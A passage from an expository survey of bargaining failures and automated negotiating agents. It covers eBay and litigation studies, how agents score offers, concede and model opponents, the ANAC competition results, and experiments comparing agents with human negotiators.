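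The table also suggests a remedy that doesn't require people to bargain better. If the seller named one price and the buyer could only accept or refuse it, the joint surplus would be close to the highest feasible level. A program could calculate a good price from past sales and refuse to reopen the talks, which a person might find difficult. The two sides together would earn more than they do now, but buyers would earn less.

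### Consumers on eBay

Consumers might miss more mutually beneficial deals than professional dealers do. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, analysed 12,012 of the eBay exchanges, covering 36 products in categories such as phones and video games. For the median product, at least 37 percent of negotiations ended without a deal even when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did.

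This estimate had to come from the offers alone, with no auction to reveal buyers' limits. A buyer who bids $150 and then walks away from $180 presumably has a limit between the two. A buyer who accepts $180 has a limit of at least $180, possibly far higher. If we assume only that people never accept prices worse than their limits or walk away from better ones, the share of pairs that could gain from a deal could be anything from the actual sale rate to 100 percent.

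Freyberger and Larsen therefore also assumed that, among exchanges with the same list price, buyers who open with higher bids have limits at least as high, and the joint surplus is at least as large. In their example, two items are each listed at $300. One buyer bids $200 and gets the item, while another bids $290 and doesn't. The first pair could gain from a deal, so under these assumptions the second pair could too. For the most popular phone, 27.6 percent of exchanges led to a sale, but by this reasoning at least 50.8 percent of pairs could have gained. At least 46 percent of the worthwhile deals therefore failed.

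The second assumption is open to doubt. A seller who lists an item at $300 and will take no less than $295 is right to refuse $290 if the buyer won't go higher, even if another seller with the same list price accepted $200. Freyberger and Larsen could partly check their assumptions, because a false one can produce a minimum that is higher than the maximum. The assumption that sellers with higher list prices always have higher limits failed this test for all 36 products, while the assumptions behind the 37 percent figure passed. But a weaker version, in which a higher bid only makes a surplus more likely, gave minimums close to the actual sale rates, which is almost no evidence of waste.

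The 37 percent for eBay is a share of the pairs who could have gained, whereas the 17 to 24 percent for used cars is a share of all pairs. As a share of pairs who could have gained, the figure for cars that dealers sold is about 21 to 26 percent. The 37 percent also includes failures that no bargainer could avoid. In the standard example, private information makes even perfect bargainers lose 44 percent of worthwhile deals, so it could in principle account for all of the 37 percent. Nobody has shown that it does, and because the 37 percent is a minimum, the true failure rate may be higher.

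The minimum rate of these failures was higher for buyers with more experience, at 35.5 percent, than for the rest, at 31.4 percent. This is only weak evidence that inexperience didn't cause many of them, because the true rates could be ranked the other way. The minimum was lower when sellers had set prices at which eBay would automatically accept or reject offers, at 30.2 percent against 36.0 percent. The setting may help people agree, or the sellers who use it may be keener to sell.

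### Self-serving views of what is fair

Experiments provide better evidence that errors cause some impasses, because researchers can give both sides the same information. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people try to settle a lawsuit, one as plaintiff and the other as defendant. Both read the same case file, and each guessed what a judge would award. People who learned their role before reading the file made guesses more favourable to their own side and settled less often than people who learned their role afterwards.

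This result probably occurs because people who know which side they are on give more weight to whatever supports it, and then sincerely expect the judge to agree. Private information about the case can't explain the result, because nobody had any. The strength of the case can't explain it either, because it didn't depend on when people learned their role.

Small differences in expectations can be enough to prevent a settlement. Suppose a trial would cost each side 5,000. The plaintiff expects an award of 60,000 and so will accept no less than 55,000. The defendant expects to pay 45,000 and so will offer no more than 50,000. A settlement is possible only if

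plaintiff's expected award − defendant's expected award ≤ the two sides' combined trial costs

The two sides' expectations differ by 15,000, which is more than their combined costs of 10,000, so they go to court. If both had expected 52,000, they could have settled anywhere between 47,000 and 57,000.

A plaintiff who expects too much from a judge is making an error, and it can be detected by comparing the forecast with what judges award in similar cases. Wanting a fair settlement may not be an error, since no fact could prove either the quiz winners or the quiz losers in the Bilkent experiment wrong about what was fair. A program could compare the plaintiff's forecast with past awards without favouring either side, but its estimate would have the same bias if the plaintiff's lawyer described only the strong parts of the case to it.

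People also hide their limits when hiding them can only hurt them. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes an experiment in which people kept shading their bids, that is, bidding as if their limits were less generous than they were, even though honesty was strictly the best strategy. For example, if the price depends only on what the seller asks, a buyer who bids below their true limit can't make the item cheaper and may lose it. Shading is sensible in most haggling, so people may be applying a useful habit where it doesn't help. A program that checked the rules first would avoid this error.

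### People who talk before they bid

Some people do better than the theoretical limit, so it may not be the most that software could achieve either. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) had people play the game in which both sides name a price and trade at the midpoint. Those who could talk beforehand captured more of the possible gains than any equilibrium allows, especially if they talked face to face. They did so mostly by agreeing on a single price that reflected both sides' values.

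In *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman let some pairs talk face to face before making offers, let others exchange written messages and allowed the rest no contact. They too found that communication helps people do better than the theory predicts. Both experiments used evenly spread values, for which the theoretical limit is about 84 percent of the possible gains.

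These results are consistent with the theorem, which already allows for conversation. If both sides care only about their own money, a buyer will understate the most they would pay in conversation just as they would in a bid, and the seller will discount what the buyer says. People can exceed the theorem's limit only by violating one of its assumptions. Most likely, many of them told the truth when a lie would have earned them more, and believed others who did the same. By the definition of error used here, that was a mistake if they cared only about money, but it increased the two sides' combined gain.

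In *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, Possajennikov and Saran (2018) ran a similar game in which the seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90. With so few possible values, self-interested players could in theory make every worthwhile trade. A seller with a cost of 10 and a buyer with a value of 30 would both name 30, while a seller with a cost of 70 and a buyer with a value of 90 would both name 70. In practice, people missed some worthwhile trades. Talking face to face helped, but some people still misstated their values and lost trades as a result.

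Communication also seems to help outside the laboratory. On May 23, 2016, eBay's German site began letting people attach messages to their offers on desktop but not in the mobile app. Backus, Blake and colleagues compared the two in *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* and estimated that the rate of failed negotiations fell by 14 percent among people who took up the feature. The benefit took time to appear, apparently because regular users had to learn what to write. This suggests that messages did more than let naturally honest people be honest, since they would have had little to learn.

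### What two perfect programs would still lose

Suppose the van's owner and the buyer hand the bargaining to programs that calculate perfectly and serve only their own principals. Neither program has a self-serving view of fairness or walks away in anger. But if each side's limit could be anywhere between 0 and 10,000, the seller's program still asks for 6,500 and the buyer's bids about 6,167, so the van doesn't sell. Faster calculation can't help, because each program is already doing the best it can for its principal.

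Programs that could prove their principals' limits to each other would not avoid the problem, because a principal who would have lied to the other side can instead give the program a false limit, which the program will then prove.

Software could recover more by running the negotiation than by bargaining for one side. Both parties could give their limits in confidence to a neutral program that applied the best feasible rule. In theory, this could save most of the gains lost in bargaining in the market Larsen studied. The program would need a good estimate of how limits are distributed, and both sides would have to accept its decision even when it refused a sale they could later see was worthwhile. If it let them reopen talks in those cases, they would have a reason to misstate their limits.

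A firm could also use an honest bargaining program. Possajennikov and Saran sometimes replaced a player with a computer that always named its true cost or value. In some versions of the game this raised the total gains, entirely because the computer was honest, since people didn't bargain any differently. But a firm might not want such a program, because in the van example an honest price earns the seller a quarter less on average. If firms instead replace people who talk frankly with programs that maximise their own side's surplus, the two sides together could end up with less. With evenly spread values, two such programs could capture at most 84 percent of the possible gains, while people who talk first can capture more.

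## How a programmed negotiator works

The two programs in the van example could calculate perfectly because each had the probability of every possible limit on the other side. Designers of working agents can rarely count on having that information. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings designed agents to bargain over services, basing them on British Telecom's procedure for quoting prices to customers. They pointed out that no program can find the best possible contract when the other side keeps its preferences secret. They settled for rules that an agent can use to seek an acceptable deal while scoring as high as possible for its own side.

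Many later agents have the same basic parts. Before the talks, the agent receives a utility function, which scores every possible agreement. On each turn it sets a target score, updates its estimate of what the other side wants and picks an offer that meets the target. It then checks whether the other side's latest offer is good enough to accept.

### Scoring an offer

People often negotiate over several issues without adding up what an offer is worth, as Rosenfeld and Kraus found. A utility function does the adding. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

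U(x) = w<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + w<sub>n</sub>V<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the proposed term for issue i, V<sub>i</sub> scores that term from 0 to 1, and w<sub>i</sub> is the issue's weight. The weights add up to 1. For the bakery, payment has a weight of 0.8 and delivery time 0.2. Payment after 15 days scores 0.75 and delivery at 7 a.m. scores 0.5, so an offer of both is worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, or 70 points on the scale used earlier.

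The weights have to come from the principal. One way to get them is to ask the principal to compare whole ranges. If the baker says that moving payment from day 60 to the day of delivery matters four times as much as moving delivery from 5 a.m. to 9 a.m., the weights must be 0.8 and 0.2. Research on agents usually skips this step and gives the program a finished utility function. Renting (2025) did the same in *Learning in automated negotiation*, but conceded that people probably don't have an exact score for every possible deal and that their preferences may change during long talks.

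Suppose the baker rushes through the questions and the program ends up with equal weights. It will then give the same score, 0.70, to bread delivered at about 6:36 a.m. with payment on delivery and to bread delivered at 9 a.m. with payment after 36 days. By the baker's real priorities, the first deal is worth 88 points and the second 52. Every later step relies on the same scores, so the program can't detect the mistake. A baker bargaining in person might at least feel uneasy about waiting 36 days to be paid.

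The weighted sum also treats issues as independent, which they may not be. The baker might not mind late payment if delivery starts late enough to save the cost of a night driver. Faratin and colleagues assumed that the two sides want opposite things on every issue, because negotiators who share an interest would quickly recognise it and settle that issue separately. The research on lose-lose agreements suggests that people often miss shared interests. If nobody tells the bakery's program that the café also wants a two-year contract, the program could end up agreeing to one year, just as the baker might.

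### Setting the target

The next part of the program decides how much to ask for at each moment. A common version of the rule from Faratin and colleagues sets the target score at time t as

u(t) = 1 − (1 − m)(t/T)<sup>1/β</sup>

where m is the lowest acceptable utility (the reservation value expressed as a score), T is the deadline and β controls the timing of concessions. The target starts at 1 and reaches m at the deadline. With m = 0.4, it develops as follows.

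| Share of time used | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Researchers call an agent with β below 1 "Boulware" and one with β above 1 a "Conceder". The original rule applies to one issue at a time, such as price. If the van's seller opens at 9,000 and will accept no less than 6,000, the asking price halfway through the negotiation is 8,906 with β = 0.2, 7,500 with β = 1 and 6,388 with β = 5.

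This rule prevents several of the errors in human offers. The target never rises again after falling, so the agent doesn't reverse its concessions. The formula has no term for the other side's offers, so a buyer who opens at 4,000 can't lower the seller's price by anchoring. It also has no term for the effort the seller has already put in.

Ignoring the other side's offers also makes the agent easy to exploit. A buyer who holds firm until the deadline will get the van for 6,000, and so take the whole surplus of 2,000. A lower β delays this result but doesn't change it. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) tested Boulware and Conceder agents against a program that only ever proposed its own favourite deal, and all of these agents had conceded completely by the deadline. Chang trained neural networks by having them bargain repeatedly with agents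 of this kind, and the networks learned to exploit them. Chang also cites earlier work in which programs that knew an opponent followed such a rule estimated its β from its offers.

The designer also has to choose β. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, argue that no single value suits a freight broker, who negotiates rates with haulage companies for thousands of loads a day. Holding out gains little and risks leaving the broker without a truck when the gap between the broker's lowest rate and target rate is only 1 or 2 percent, but it can save a substantial amount of money when the gap is 15 percent. They therefore set β to 3 divided by the gap in percent.

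This creates a new problem if the target changes during the talks. Suppose the broker's lowest rate is $1,800, the target is $1,836 and there are ten rounds. The gap is 2 percent, so β is 1.5 and the offer in round five is $1,823. Then fuel prices jump and the firm's pricing model raises the target to $2,160. The gap is now 20 percent and β drops to 0.15, which gives an offer of $1,812 in round six. The broker can now pay far more, yet its offer has fallen by $11, which a haulage company would probably see as bad faith.

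Nguyen and colleagues solved the problem by finding the point on the new curve that matches the last offer and continuing from there. They proved that offers then never fall, and found no retractions in 115,125 simulated negotiations between programs. The simulations can't show how much a retraction would annoy a real haulier.

### Copying the other side's concessions

An agent can protect itself from an opponent who never moves by conceding only in return for concessions. Suppose the van's buyer goes from 6,000 to 6,300 when the seller is asking 9,000. Faratin and colleagues describe a proportional version of this rule, in which the seller's program multiplies its price by 6,000/6,300 and asks for 8,571. In an absolute version, it comes down by the same 300, to 8,700. Another version averages the other side's recent changes, so one odd offer has less influence.

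If the buyer repeats 6,000 all day, a pure imitator stays at 9,000. It concedes nothing to the stubborn buyer, but the two of them lose a deal worth 2,000 to them together. Faratin and colleagues therefore let designers mix the rules. If the clock rule gives 8,900, imitation gives 8,700, and the clock rule has three times the weight, the program asks for 8,850. They also added a small random change to the absolute version of imitation to help the agent when it gets stuck.

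Imitation is harder with several issues, because the program has to measure the other side's concession before it can match it. Suppose the café agrees to take its bread an hour later. The café loses 20 points, but the bakery gains only 5. If the bakery's program matches the bakery's gain, it will give up 5 points in return. It can do this by delivering an hour earlier, which is worth 20 points to the café, or by waiting about four days longer for payment, which gives the café little more than 1 point in return for its 20. To choose well, the program needs information about what the café values.

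### Estimating the other side's priorities

An opponent model is meant to prevent the fixed-pie error by learning the other side's priorities from its offers. The model in Hindriks and Tykhonov's *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (2008) starts with a list of possible priorities, each with a probability. After every offer, it raises the probability of priorities that would explain the offer and lowers the rest.

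A simplified version for the bakery needs only two hypotheses. Under hypothesis D, the café puts 80 points on delivery and 20 on payment. Under hypothesis P, it puts 80 on payment and 20 on delivery, as the bakery does. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent.

To learn anything from an offer, the program must assume something about how the café bargains. Hindriks and Tykhonov assumed that an opponent opens with its favourite deal and then concedes steadily, so that its offer after t rounds is worth about 1 − 0.05t to it. After four rounds, an offer should be worth about 0.80 to the café. Suppose it now proposes payment after 30 days and delivery at 5 a.m. That is worth 0.90 under D and 0.60 under P, so D fits better. The probability of such an offer under hypothesis h is proportional to

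exp(−(u<sub>h</sub> − 0.80)<sup>2</sup> / 2σ<sup>2</sup>)

where u<sub>h</sub> is the offer's value to the café under that hypothesis and σ is how far the designer expects real offers to stray from the steady path. With σ = 0.1, this gives 0.607 for D and 0.135 for P. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of D:

(0.5 × 0.607) / (0.5 × 0.607 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 0.82

One offer has moved the estimate from 50 to 82 percent. With σ = 0.05, the same offer would have moved it to 99.8 percent. The estimate depends heavily on σ, and Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too much confidence in the assumed bargaining pattern can produce wrong conclusions.

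Their full method covers every possible ranking of the issues and several shapes of preference within each issue. Ten issues can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so for larger negotiations they updated the estimate for each issue separately, which is faster but less exact.

### Searching among equally good offers

Once the program has a target score and an opponent model, it can search all the offers that meet the target and choose the one the other side should like best. If none of them would be better for the other side than its last offer, it lowers the target and searches again. It therefore looks for a trade between issues before it concedes anything, while many people split the difference on each issue without looking for a trade.

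Suppose the bakery's target is 0.80. Payment on delivery with bread at 5 a.m. meets it, and so does payment after 15 days with bread at 9 a.m. Under hypothesis D, the first offer is worth 80 points to the café and the second 5. Under hypothesis P, both are worth 20, because the two sides' scores always add up to 100. The program will choose the first offer as long as it gives D any probability, whereas a baker who is certain that the pie is fixed has no reason to prefer either.

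Hindriks and Tykhonov tested this method against a program that used an older one, which chooses offers similar to the ones it receives. In a four-issue negotiation with 810,000 possible deals, the agent that learned its opponent's priorities scored 0.83 and its opponent 0.76. An agent that conceded without an opponent model scored 0.64 and its opponent 0.56. Learning helped both sides by about the same amount. In a ten-issue negotiation, however, the learning agents stayed about as close to efficient deals as agents using the older method did.

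### People whose offers mislead the model

People may not concede as the model assumes. Suppose the café's owner thinks the baker must want a later start, so she kindly gives way on the issue that matters most to her, offering 7 a.m. while still asking for 60 days to pay. The bakery's program would calculate an 82 percent probability for the wrong hypothesis, P. Johnson and Gratch (2020), in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations*, describe this as a known weakness of models that learn from offers, because an offer may reflect both what people want and what they think the other side wants.

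The mistake does no harm in the bakery's case, because the program would still propose the good trade. It would lead to a worse trade if the bakery put 60 points on payment and 40 on delivery. Two offers would then be worth 60 to the bakery: payment on delivery with bread at 5 a.m., which is worth 80 to the café, and payment after 40 days with bread at 9 a.m., which is worth only 13 to the café. The program's wrong estimate puts the first at 31 for the café and the second at 46, so it proposes the second.

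A person's offers may also follow no stable utility function, for example if the café's owner changes her mind during the talks about what matters. The probabilities may then never settle. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest that an agent facing an erratic opponent could hold firm and wait for an acceptable offer. This may be sensible against a program that proposes deals at random, but a confused person might leave.

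Even with a correct model, the best-scoring offer may fail. On eBay, people were more likely to accept an exact split of the difference than an offer slightly better for them. Yet Lin and Kraus note in *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* that even designers who no longer assume a fully rational opponent tend to assume that people prefer the offer with the higher utility. A café owner who believes that one side's gain must be the other's loss might also be suspicious of a baker who volunteers 5 a.m. delivery, and Johnson and Gratch mention research suggesting that people sometimes reject good trades out of such suspicion.

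Some agents built to bargain with people learn nothing from offers. One of these is Pinocchio, the standard agent on IAGO, a platform for negotiations between people and programs. It starts by assuming a fixed pie and changes its estimate of the person's preferences only when they state one outright. If someone keeps asking for the salary and giving up the vacation days but never mentions a preference, Pinocchio ignores the pattern. It is designed to copy the biases of inexperienced negotiators, which Johnson and Gratch think makes it ideal for examining how well people create value with a novice. Programs that bargain with each other usually ignore statements as cheap talk and learn only from offers.

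Johnson and Gratch gave Pinocchio a simple way to learn from offers by comparing how much of each issue a person claims with how much they leave for the agent. This made its estimates of people's priorities more accurate but did not lead to better deals. An agent therefore also needs to be able to turn what it learns into an offer that the person will accept.

### Deciding when to accept

In the last step, the agent compares the other side's offer with the counteroffer it plans to send. Under the rule used by Faratin and colleagues, it accepts if the other side's offer scores higher. This prevents it from continuing to haggle when it has already been offered a better deal than the one it was about to request. Because the target never falls below m, the agent can't accept a money-losing deal, as a person might out of impatience or a wish to be agreeable, provided that m is correct.

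Under this rule, the agent can still refuse good offers too late in the talks. With β = 0.2 and m = 0.4, its target is 0.65 when 90 percent of the time has passed, so it will refuse an offer of 0.60. In a three-minute negotiation, the agent makes about 40 percent of its total concession in the last 18 seconds, when a person may have time to read only one or two more offers.

An agent that accepts an offer early may miss a better one, and one that waits may end up with nothing. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) call this the acceptance dilemma in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*. They proposed keeping the usual acceptance rule but adding a second one near the deadline. With six seconds left, for instance, the agent compares the current offer with those from the previous six seconds. If it is at least as good as the best of them, a better one probably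 won't arrive in time, so the agent accepts. In a variant, the offer only has to match their average.

In experiments with programs, these combined rules did better than most of the simple ones. They work by comparing offers, and a program may send hundreds in a few seconds. A person might send only one, which leaves the agent with nothing to compare it to.

A fixed minimum can do even more damage. ValueModelAgent, a program in the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, never accepted a deal worth less than 0.7 to it. In most of the contest's scenarios this did little harm because both sides could score well above 0.7. In the Energy scenario, where an electricity company and a large customer had strongly opposed interests, ValueModelAgent averaged 0.037, while the best program averaged 0.682.

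### What the annual competition measures

Researchers have held this competition every year since 2010 to compare programs on equal terms. In the 2011 edition, which Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues analysed, 18 teams entered programs and eight reached the final. The programs bargained in pairs, with three minutes for each negotiation. The organisers gave each program its own utility function but no information about its opponent's. The program with the highest average score won.

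A program called HardHeaded won with a score of 0.749, just ahead of Gahboninho with 0.740. HardHeaded follows a fixed concession schedule, estimates the opponent's priorities by counting how often the opponent asks for each term, and picks the offers that the opponent should like best. It conceded less than any other finalist to an opponent that conceded steadily.

HardHeaded's success depended on opponents that would adapt to it. Across all eight scenarios, it averaged 0.91 against IAMhaggler2011, one of the more flexible finalists, and 0.58 against a copy of itself. In the Energy scenario, two copies never reached a deal. In an analysis of that scenario where teams could switch to any finalist's program, no team would have a reason to switch once seven were using Gahboninho and one was using HardHeaded. The team using HardHeaded would score highest, but a second team that switched to it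 would score lower than it had with Gahboninho.

The ranking therefore depends on which other programs take part. Renting found this to be a general problem with average scores and argued that a new program that beats the previous winners may only suit that particular group better. There may be no true order, because A can do better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Despite its high average score, the top program in one of Renting's comparisons failed to reach a deal in about 11 percent of its negotiations.

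The results are even less informative about bargaining with people. The finalists in 2011 could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes. Several of them proposed random deals above their target score, which worked well because they could try so many. A person would see only a handful of these offers and might reasonably conclude that they reflected no clear goal. An opponent model that needs hundreds of offers to become accurate would also have very little data.

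The contest also removed most of the reasons to treat an opponent well. Its rules prevented programs from using information from earlier negotiations, so a program that had bargained harshly in one session faced no retaliation in the next. Renting points out that programs don't respond to social norms and can bargain more aggressively than people would find comfortable. A café owner who feels cheated may refuse a profitable deal or buy her bread elsewhere next year. Lin and Kraus concluded that researchers must test agents meant to negotiate with people on actual people, and that even programs written to imitate imperfect human reasoning are no substitute. In some later contests, including the one in 2017, programs did bargain with people.

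Negotiations between people also take a different form from those in the 2011 contest, where the two sides took turns and every offer had to cover every issue. Mell and Gratch, in *Grumpy & Pinocchio* (2017), describe how people make partial offers, ask questions, show anger, lie about their preferences and reopen points that seemed settled. They built IAGO to allow for most of this, and advise designers to leave pauses between an agent's messages so that a person can keep up. If the café's owner says "I might manage 30 days if you can do something about the mornings", she reveals her priorities more clearly than several complete offers would, but a program written for the 2011 contest has no way to receive that sentence.

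## Programmed and trained negotiators tested against people

Researchers were testing negotiating programs against people long before language models existed. In the 1980s, Kraus and Lehmann built Diplomat to play the board game Diplomacy, in which players make alliances and often break them. Lin and Kraus report that it played well and that most opponents could not tell which player was the program. But the games took so long that Kraus and Lehmann could not run enough of them for a statistical test.

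Later experiments used shorter tasks and more people, mostly students. The programs usually exchanged structured offers and stock phrases rather than conversing freely. The results are an outdated guide to what software can do, but are still useful evidence of where people lose value and who benefits when a program takes over.

### A fishing dispute with open score sheets

In March 1995 a Canadian patrol ship fired on and captured a Spanish trawler that Canada accused of fishing turbot illegally in the North Atlantic. *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations* (Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues, 2008) turned the dispute into a negotiation exercise. The main issue was the total catch for the season, which Canada wanted low and Spain wanted high. Canada could also pay to remove up to 20 Spanish ships, Spain could cut its fleet's pollution by up to half, and either side could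 impose trade sanctions. Either could also walk out and use force, though there was always a deal that both should have preferred. Each side knew how the other scored every outcome.

The agent planned backwards from the deadline. It worked out which deals both sides should accept in the last round, used that to work out which they should accept in the round before, and so on back to the start. This produces an equilibrium, but people don't necessarily follow one. Lin and Kraus report that people grew frustrated with agents that stuck to an equilibrium strategy, because the agents kept repeating the same offer, and that the talks often failed. Kraus and colleagues therefore added rules of thumb to make their agent more flexible. The agent could also answer an unwelcome demand with a stock complaint about fairness.

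Computer science students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel negotiated 15 times with each other and 30 times with the agent, for up to five extra points on their course grade. The table shows the average scores when they reached agreement.

| Negotiators | Canada | Spain | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 612 | 723 | 1,336 |
| Person as Canada, agent as Spain | 599 | 845 | 1,445 |
| Agent as Canada, person as Spain | 607 | 827 | 1,434 |

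As Spain, the agent earned 122 points more than people did in that role, and its opponents earned 13 fewer than usual. As Canada, it did about as well as people, while its opponents earned 104 points more. The joint score rose by about 100 points in both cases, but the agent's principal would have received that gain only when the agent played Spain.

Much of the extra value came from the payments for removing ships, which benefited both countries. Pairs of people agreed to remove an average of 13.5 ships, while deals with the agent always removed all 20. Private information can't explain why people removed fewer, because the score sheets were open and each side could see that the other would also gain. This is good evidence of a human error that makes agreements worse for both sides, and it resembles the lose-lose agreements that Thompson and Hrebec found. However, the open score sheets also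 gave the agent an advantage it would rarely have elsewhere.

The agent's results are less impressive when the averages include talks that ended in a walkout. Pairs of people averaged a joint score of 1,264. (The paper prints 1,246, but the two sides' scores add up to 1,264.) The average was 1,397 with the agent as Spain and 1,286 with the agent as Canada, so almost all of the joint gain disappeared when the agent played Canada.

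Kraus and colleagues also had the agent play Spain, under an invented country name, in 48 negotiations with politics students at the University of Maryland. The agent averaged 848 points when it reached a deal, almost the same as in Israel. Its opponents averaged 568, significantly less than the Israeli students' 599, although the Maryland students had training in negotiation. Kraus and colleagues suspected that the Maryland students cared less about points and more about negotiating the way they thought people should. If so, some of the gap between people and programs in these experiments may come from people who weren't trying to maximise their score.

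### Programs that had to guess

Most negotiators can't see the other side's score sheet, so QOAgent, a later program from some of the same researchers, starts with a short list of opponent types, such as one that cares about the short term and another that cares about the long term. After each move it updates its estimate of which type it is facing. It then chooses offers partly by comparing their worst outcomes, instead of just maximising its expected score.

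According to Lin and Kraus's review, QOAgent reached more agreements and scored higher than people, and the joint score rose when it took part. An earlier paper, *An Automated Agent for Bilateral Negotiations with Bounded Rational Agents* (Wilkenfeld, Barry and colleagues, 2006), reported more mixed results. The agent did significantly better than people in one role, where it also reached more agreements, but there was no significant difference in the other.

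People can also improve with very little practice. In *Training with Automated Agents Improves People's Behavior in Negotiation and Coordination Tasks*, Lin, Gal and colleagues (2012) had 269 people negotiate with QOAgent without telling them it was a program. Some negotiated a job contract with 1,296 possible versions, and others a tobacco treaty, representing Britain or Zimbabwe. The control group had no practice. Others first practised with another person or a different program, or wrote a negotiating program of their own. The table shows the average scores against QOAgent for the control group and for those who practised by negotiating.

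| Role | No practice | After practice with a person | After practice with a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 432 | 449 | 469 |
| Job candidate | 321 | 384 | 433 |
| Britain | 335 | 366 | 301 |
| Zimbabwe | −320 | −269 | −45 |

Practice with a program led to significantly higher scores in every role except that of Britain. Practice with a person had a significant effect only for the job candidate. But when Lin and colleagues compared the training methods directly, most of the differences were not significant, so it is unclear whether practicing with a program is better than practicing with a person.

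One practice session of at most 28 minutes raised the job candidates' average by over 100 points. A program that beats people new to an exercise may therefore be winning mainly because of their inexperience, and might have no advantage over professionals.

The choice of opponent can also distort a comparison. The buyer–seller tests described at the start used an agent that Jonker helped design. Lin and Kraus explain that it first took its user's preferences and then bargained alone, guessing the other side's priorities from its offers. Program buyers usually outscored human buyers, but the programs had bargained with programs and the people with people. The program buyers may have done well because the program sellers were soft bargainers. Human buyers did even better against those sellers.

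In *Design and Evaluation of Agent-Based Negotiation Heuristic for Online Negotiations*, Chari and Agrawal (2004) avoided this problem by giving people and programs the same kind of opponent. Eight people alternated between buying goods themselves and having an agent buy for them, and all the sellers were programs. The agents paid about the same price as the people but obtained longer interest-free credit, averaging 4.5 months against 3.8 when goods were scarce and 4.4 against 3.5 when they were plentiful. Chari and Agrawal concluded that agents were better at bargaining over several issues.

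Eight people are a small sample for that conclusion, and the rules may have held them back. Some participants asked to lower their price offer in return for giving way on credit, but the experiment didn't allow that trade. When goods were scarce, the agents completed only four purchases, while the people completed nine. A measure that counts only completed purchases can't show whether the longer credit was worth the missed purchases.

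### Tough sellers and yielding sellers

The trade-off between the quality and number of deals appears more clearly in two larger experiments at Concordia University in Montreal. In *An experimental study of software agent negotiations with humans*, Vahidov, Kersten and Saade (2014) had students buy a computer either from a program using one of five concession tactics or from another student. Most types of program earned more per deal than the student sellers and also closed more deals. Among the programs, the toughest earned the most per deal, while the most yielding reached the most agreements.

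The follow-up, *Human-Agent Negotiations* (Vahidov, Kersten and Yu, 2017), gives detailed figures. Programs sold mobile phone plans to people over two days, with either five or ten issues to settle. The tough program conceded little until near the deadline, while the yielding one made its large concessions early. Two others switched from one approach to the other partway through. Scores for each side ran from 0 to 100, and the last two columns count a failed negotiation as zero.

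| Seller's program | Agreement rate | Seller's score per deal | Seller's score per negotiation | Buyer's score per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 54% | 73.7 | 39.5 | 6.7 |
| Yielding | 87% | 46.7 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| Yielding, then tough | 76% | 51.9 | 39.4 | 18.5 |
| Tough, then yielding | 66% | 50.5 | 33.3 | 15.7 |

The tough program earned 58 percent more than the yielding one in negotiations that ended in a contract, but slightly less when failed negotiations count as zero. Buyers also did far better with the yielding program, averaging 33.1 points instead of 6.7. The two sides' points may not be comparable, but both sides averaged more with the yielding program, so it was better on this measure however one weighs them.

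The best tactic for the seller depended on the number of issues. With five issues, the tough program averaged 46.5 per negotiation and the yielding one 41.2. With ten, the tough program averaged only 30.1, while the yielding one averaged 39.2. Vahidov and colleagues suggest that negotiating more issues takes people more mental effort, which makes agreement harder. According to the abstract, the yielding-then-tough program did best on average, but in the paper's figures it came slightly behind the plain yielding one.

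The analysis also left out more than half of the 754 people who completed the task. The researchers kept only the 368 who made more than one offer, to exclude people who hadn't taken the task seriously. But this rule also excludes buyers who happily accept the program's first offer and buyers who leave because they find it insulting. Including the first group would raise the program's average and including the second would lower it, so the rule's effect on the results is hard to guess.

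According to the paper, the agents in this experiment earned over twice as much as the human buyers, about 43 points per negotiation against 20 in the five-issue version. But buyers and sellers had different score sheets, and the experiment had no human sellers, who might have had the same advantage. The 2014 experiment is better evidence that the programs outperformed people.

Buyers in these tests also couldn't go to another seller. In a 2012 experiment that the follow-up describes, one buyer negotiated with three sellers at once and chose one. Yielding programs won the contract more often than human sellers, and tough programs never won it. A firm with competitors could therefore lose far more from a tough program than the phone-plan results suggest.

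Programs can also lose deals by being too passive. AutONA, an agent that bargained over price and quantity, pushed so little that it left many negotiations unfinished, and at first it did worse than people. After its designers adjusted its settings, it did about as well as people. They expected other markets to need different settings.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several kinds of software. It found that Bayesian agents, which bargained aggressively, earned the most even though others often rejected their proposals.

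### Learning what people will accept

The sellers in Montreal followed concession schedules their designers had chosen in advance. Other programs learned from people's responses, including one that Katz and Kraus built for the take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum game. It played each person once and used the result to adjust its offer to the next.

Suppose the program offers someone 40 out of 100 and the person accepts. It offers the next person less, and records that offers above 40 would probably have succeeded. If that person refuses 30, it raises its next offer and assumes that anything below 30 would have failed too. Each answer therefore gives it information about many offers it never made. The program earned more than people did on average, and a later version that kept separate records for men and women earned more still.

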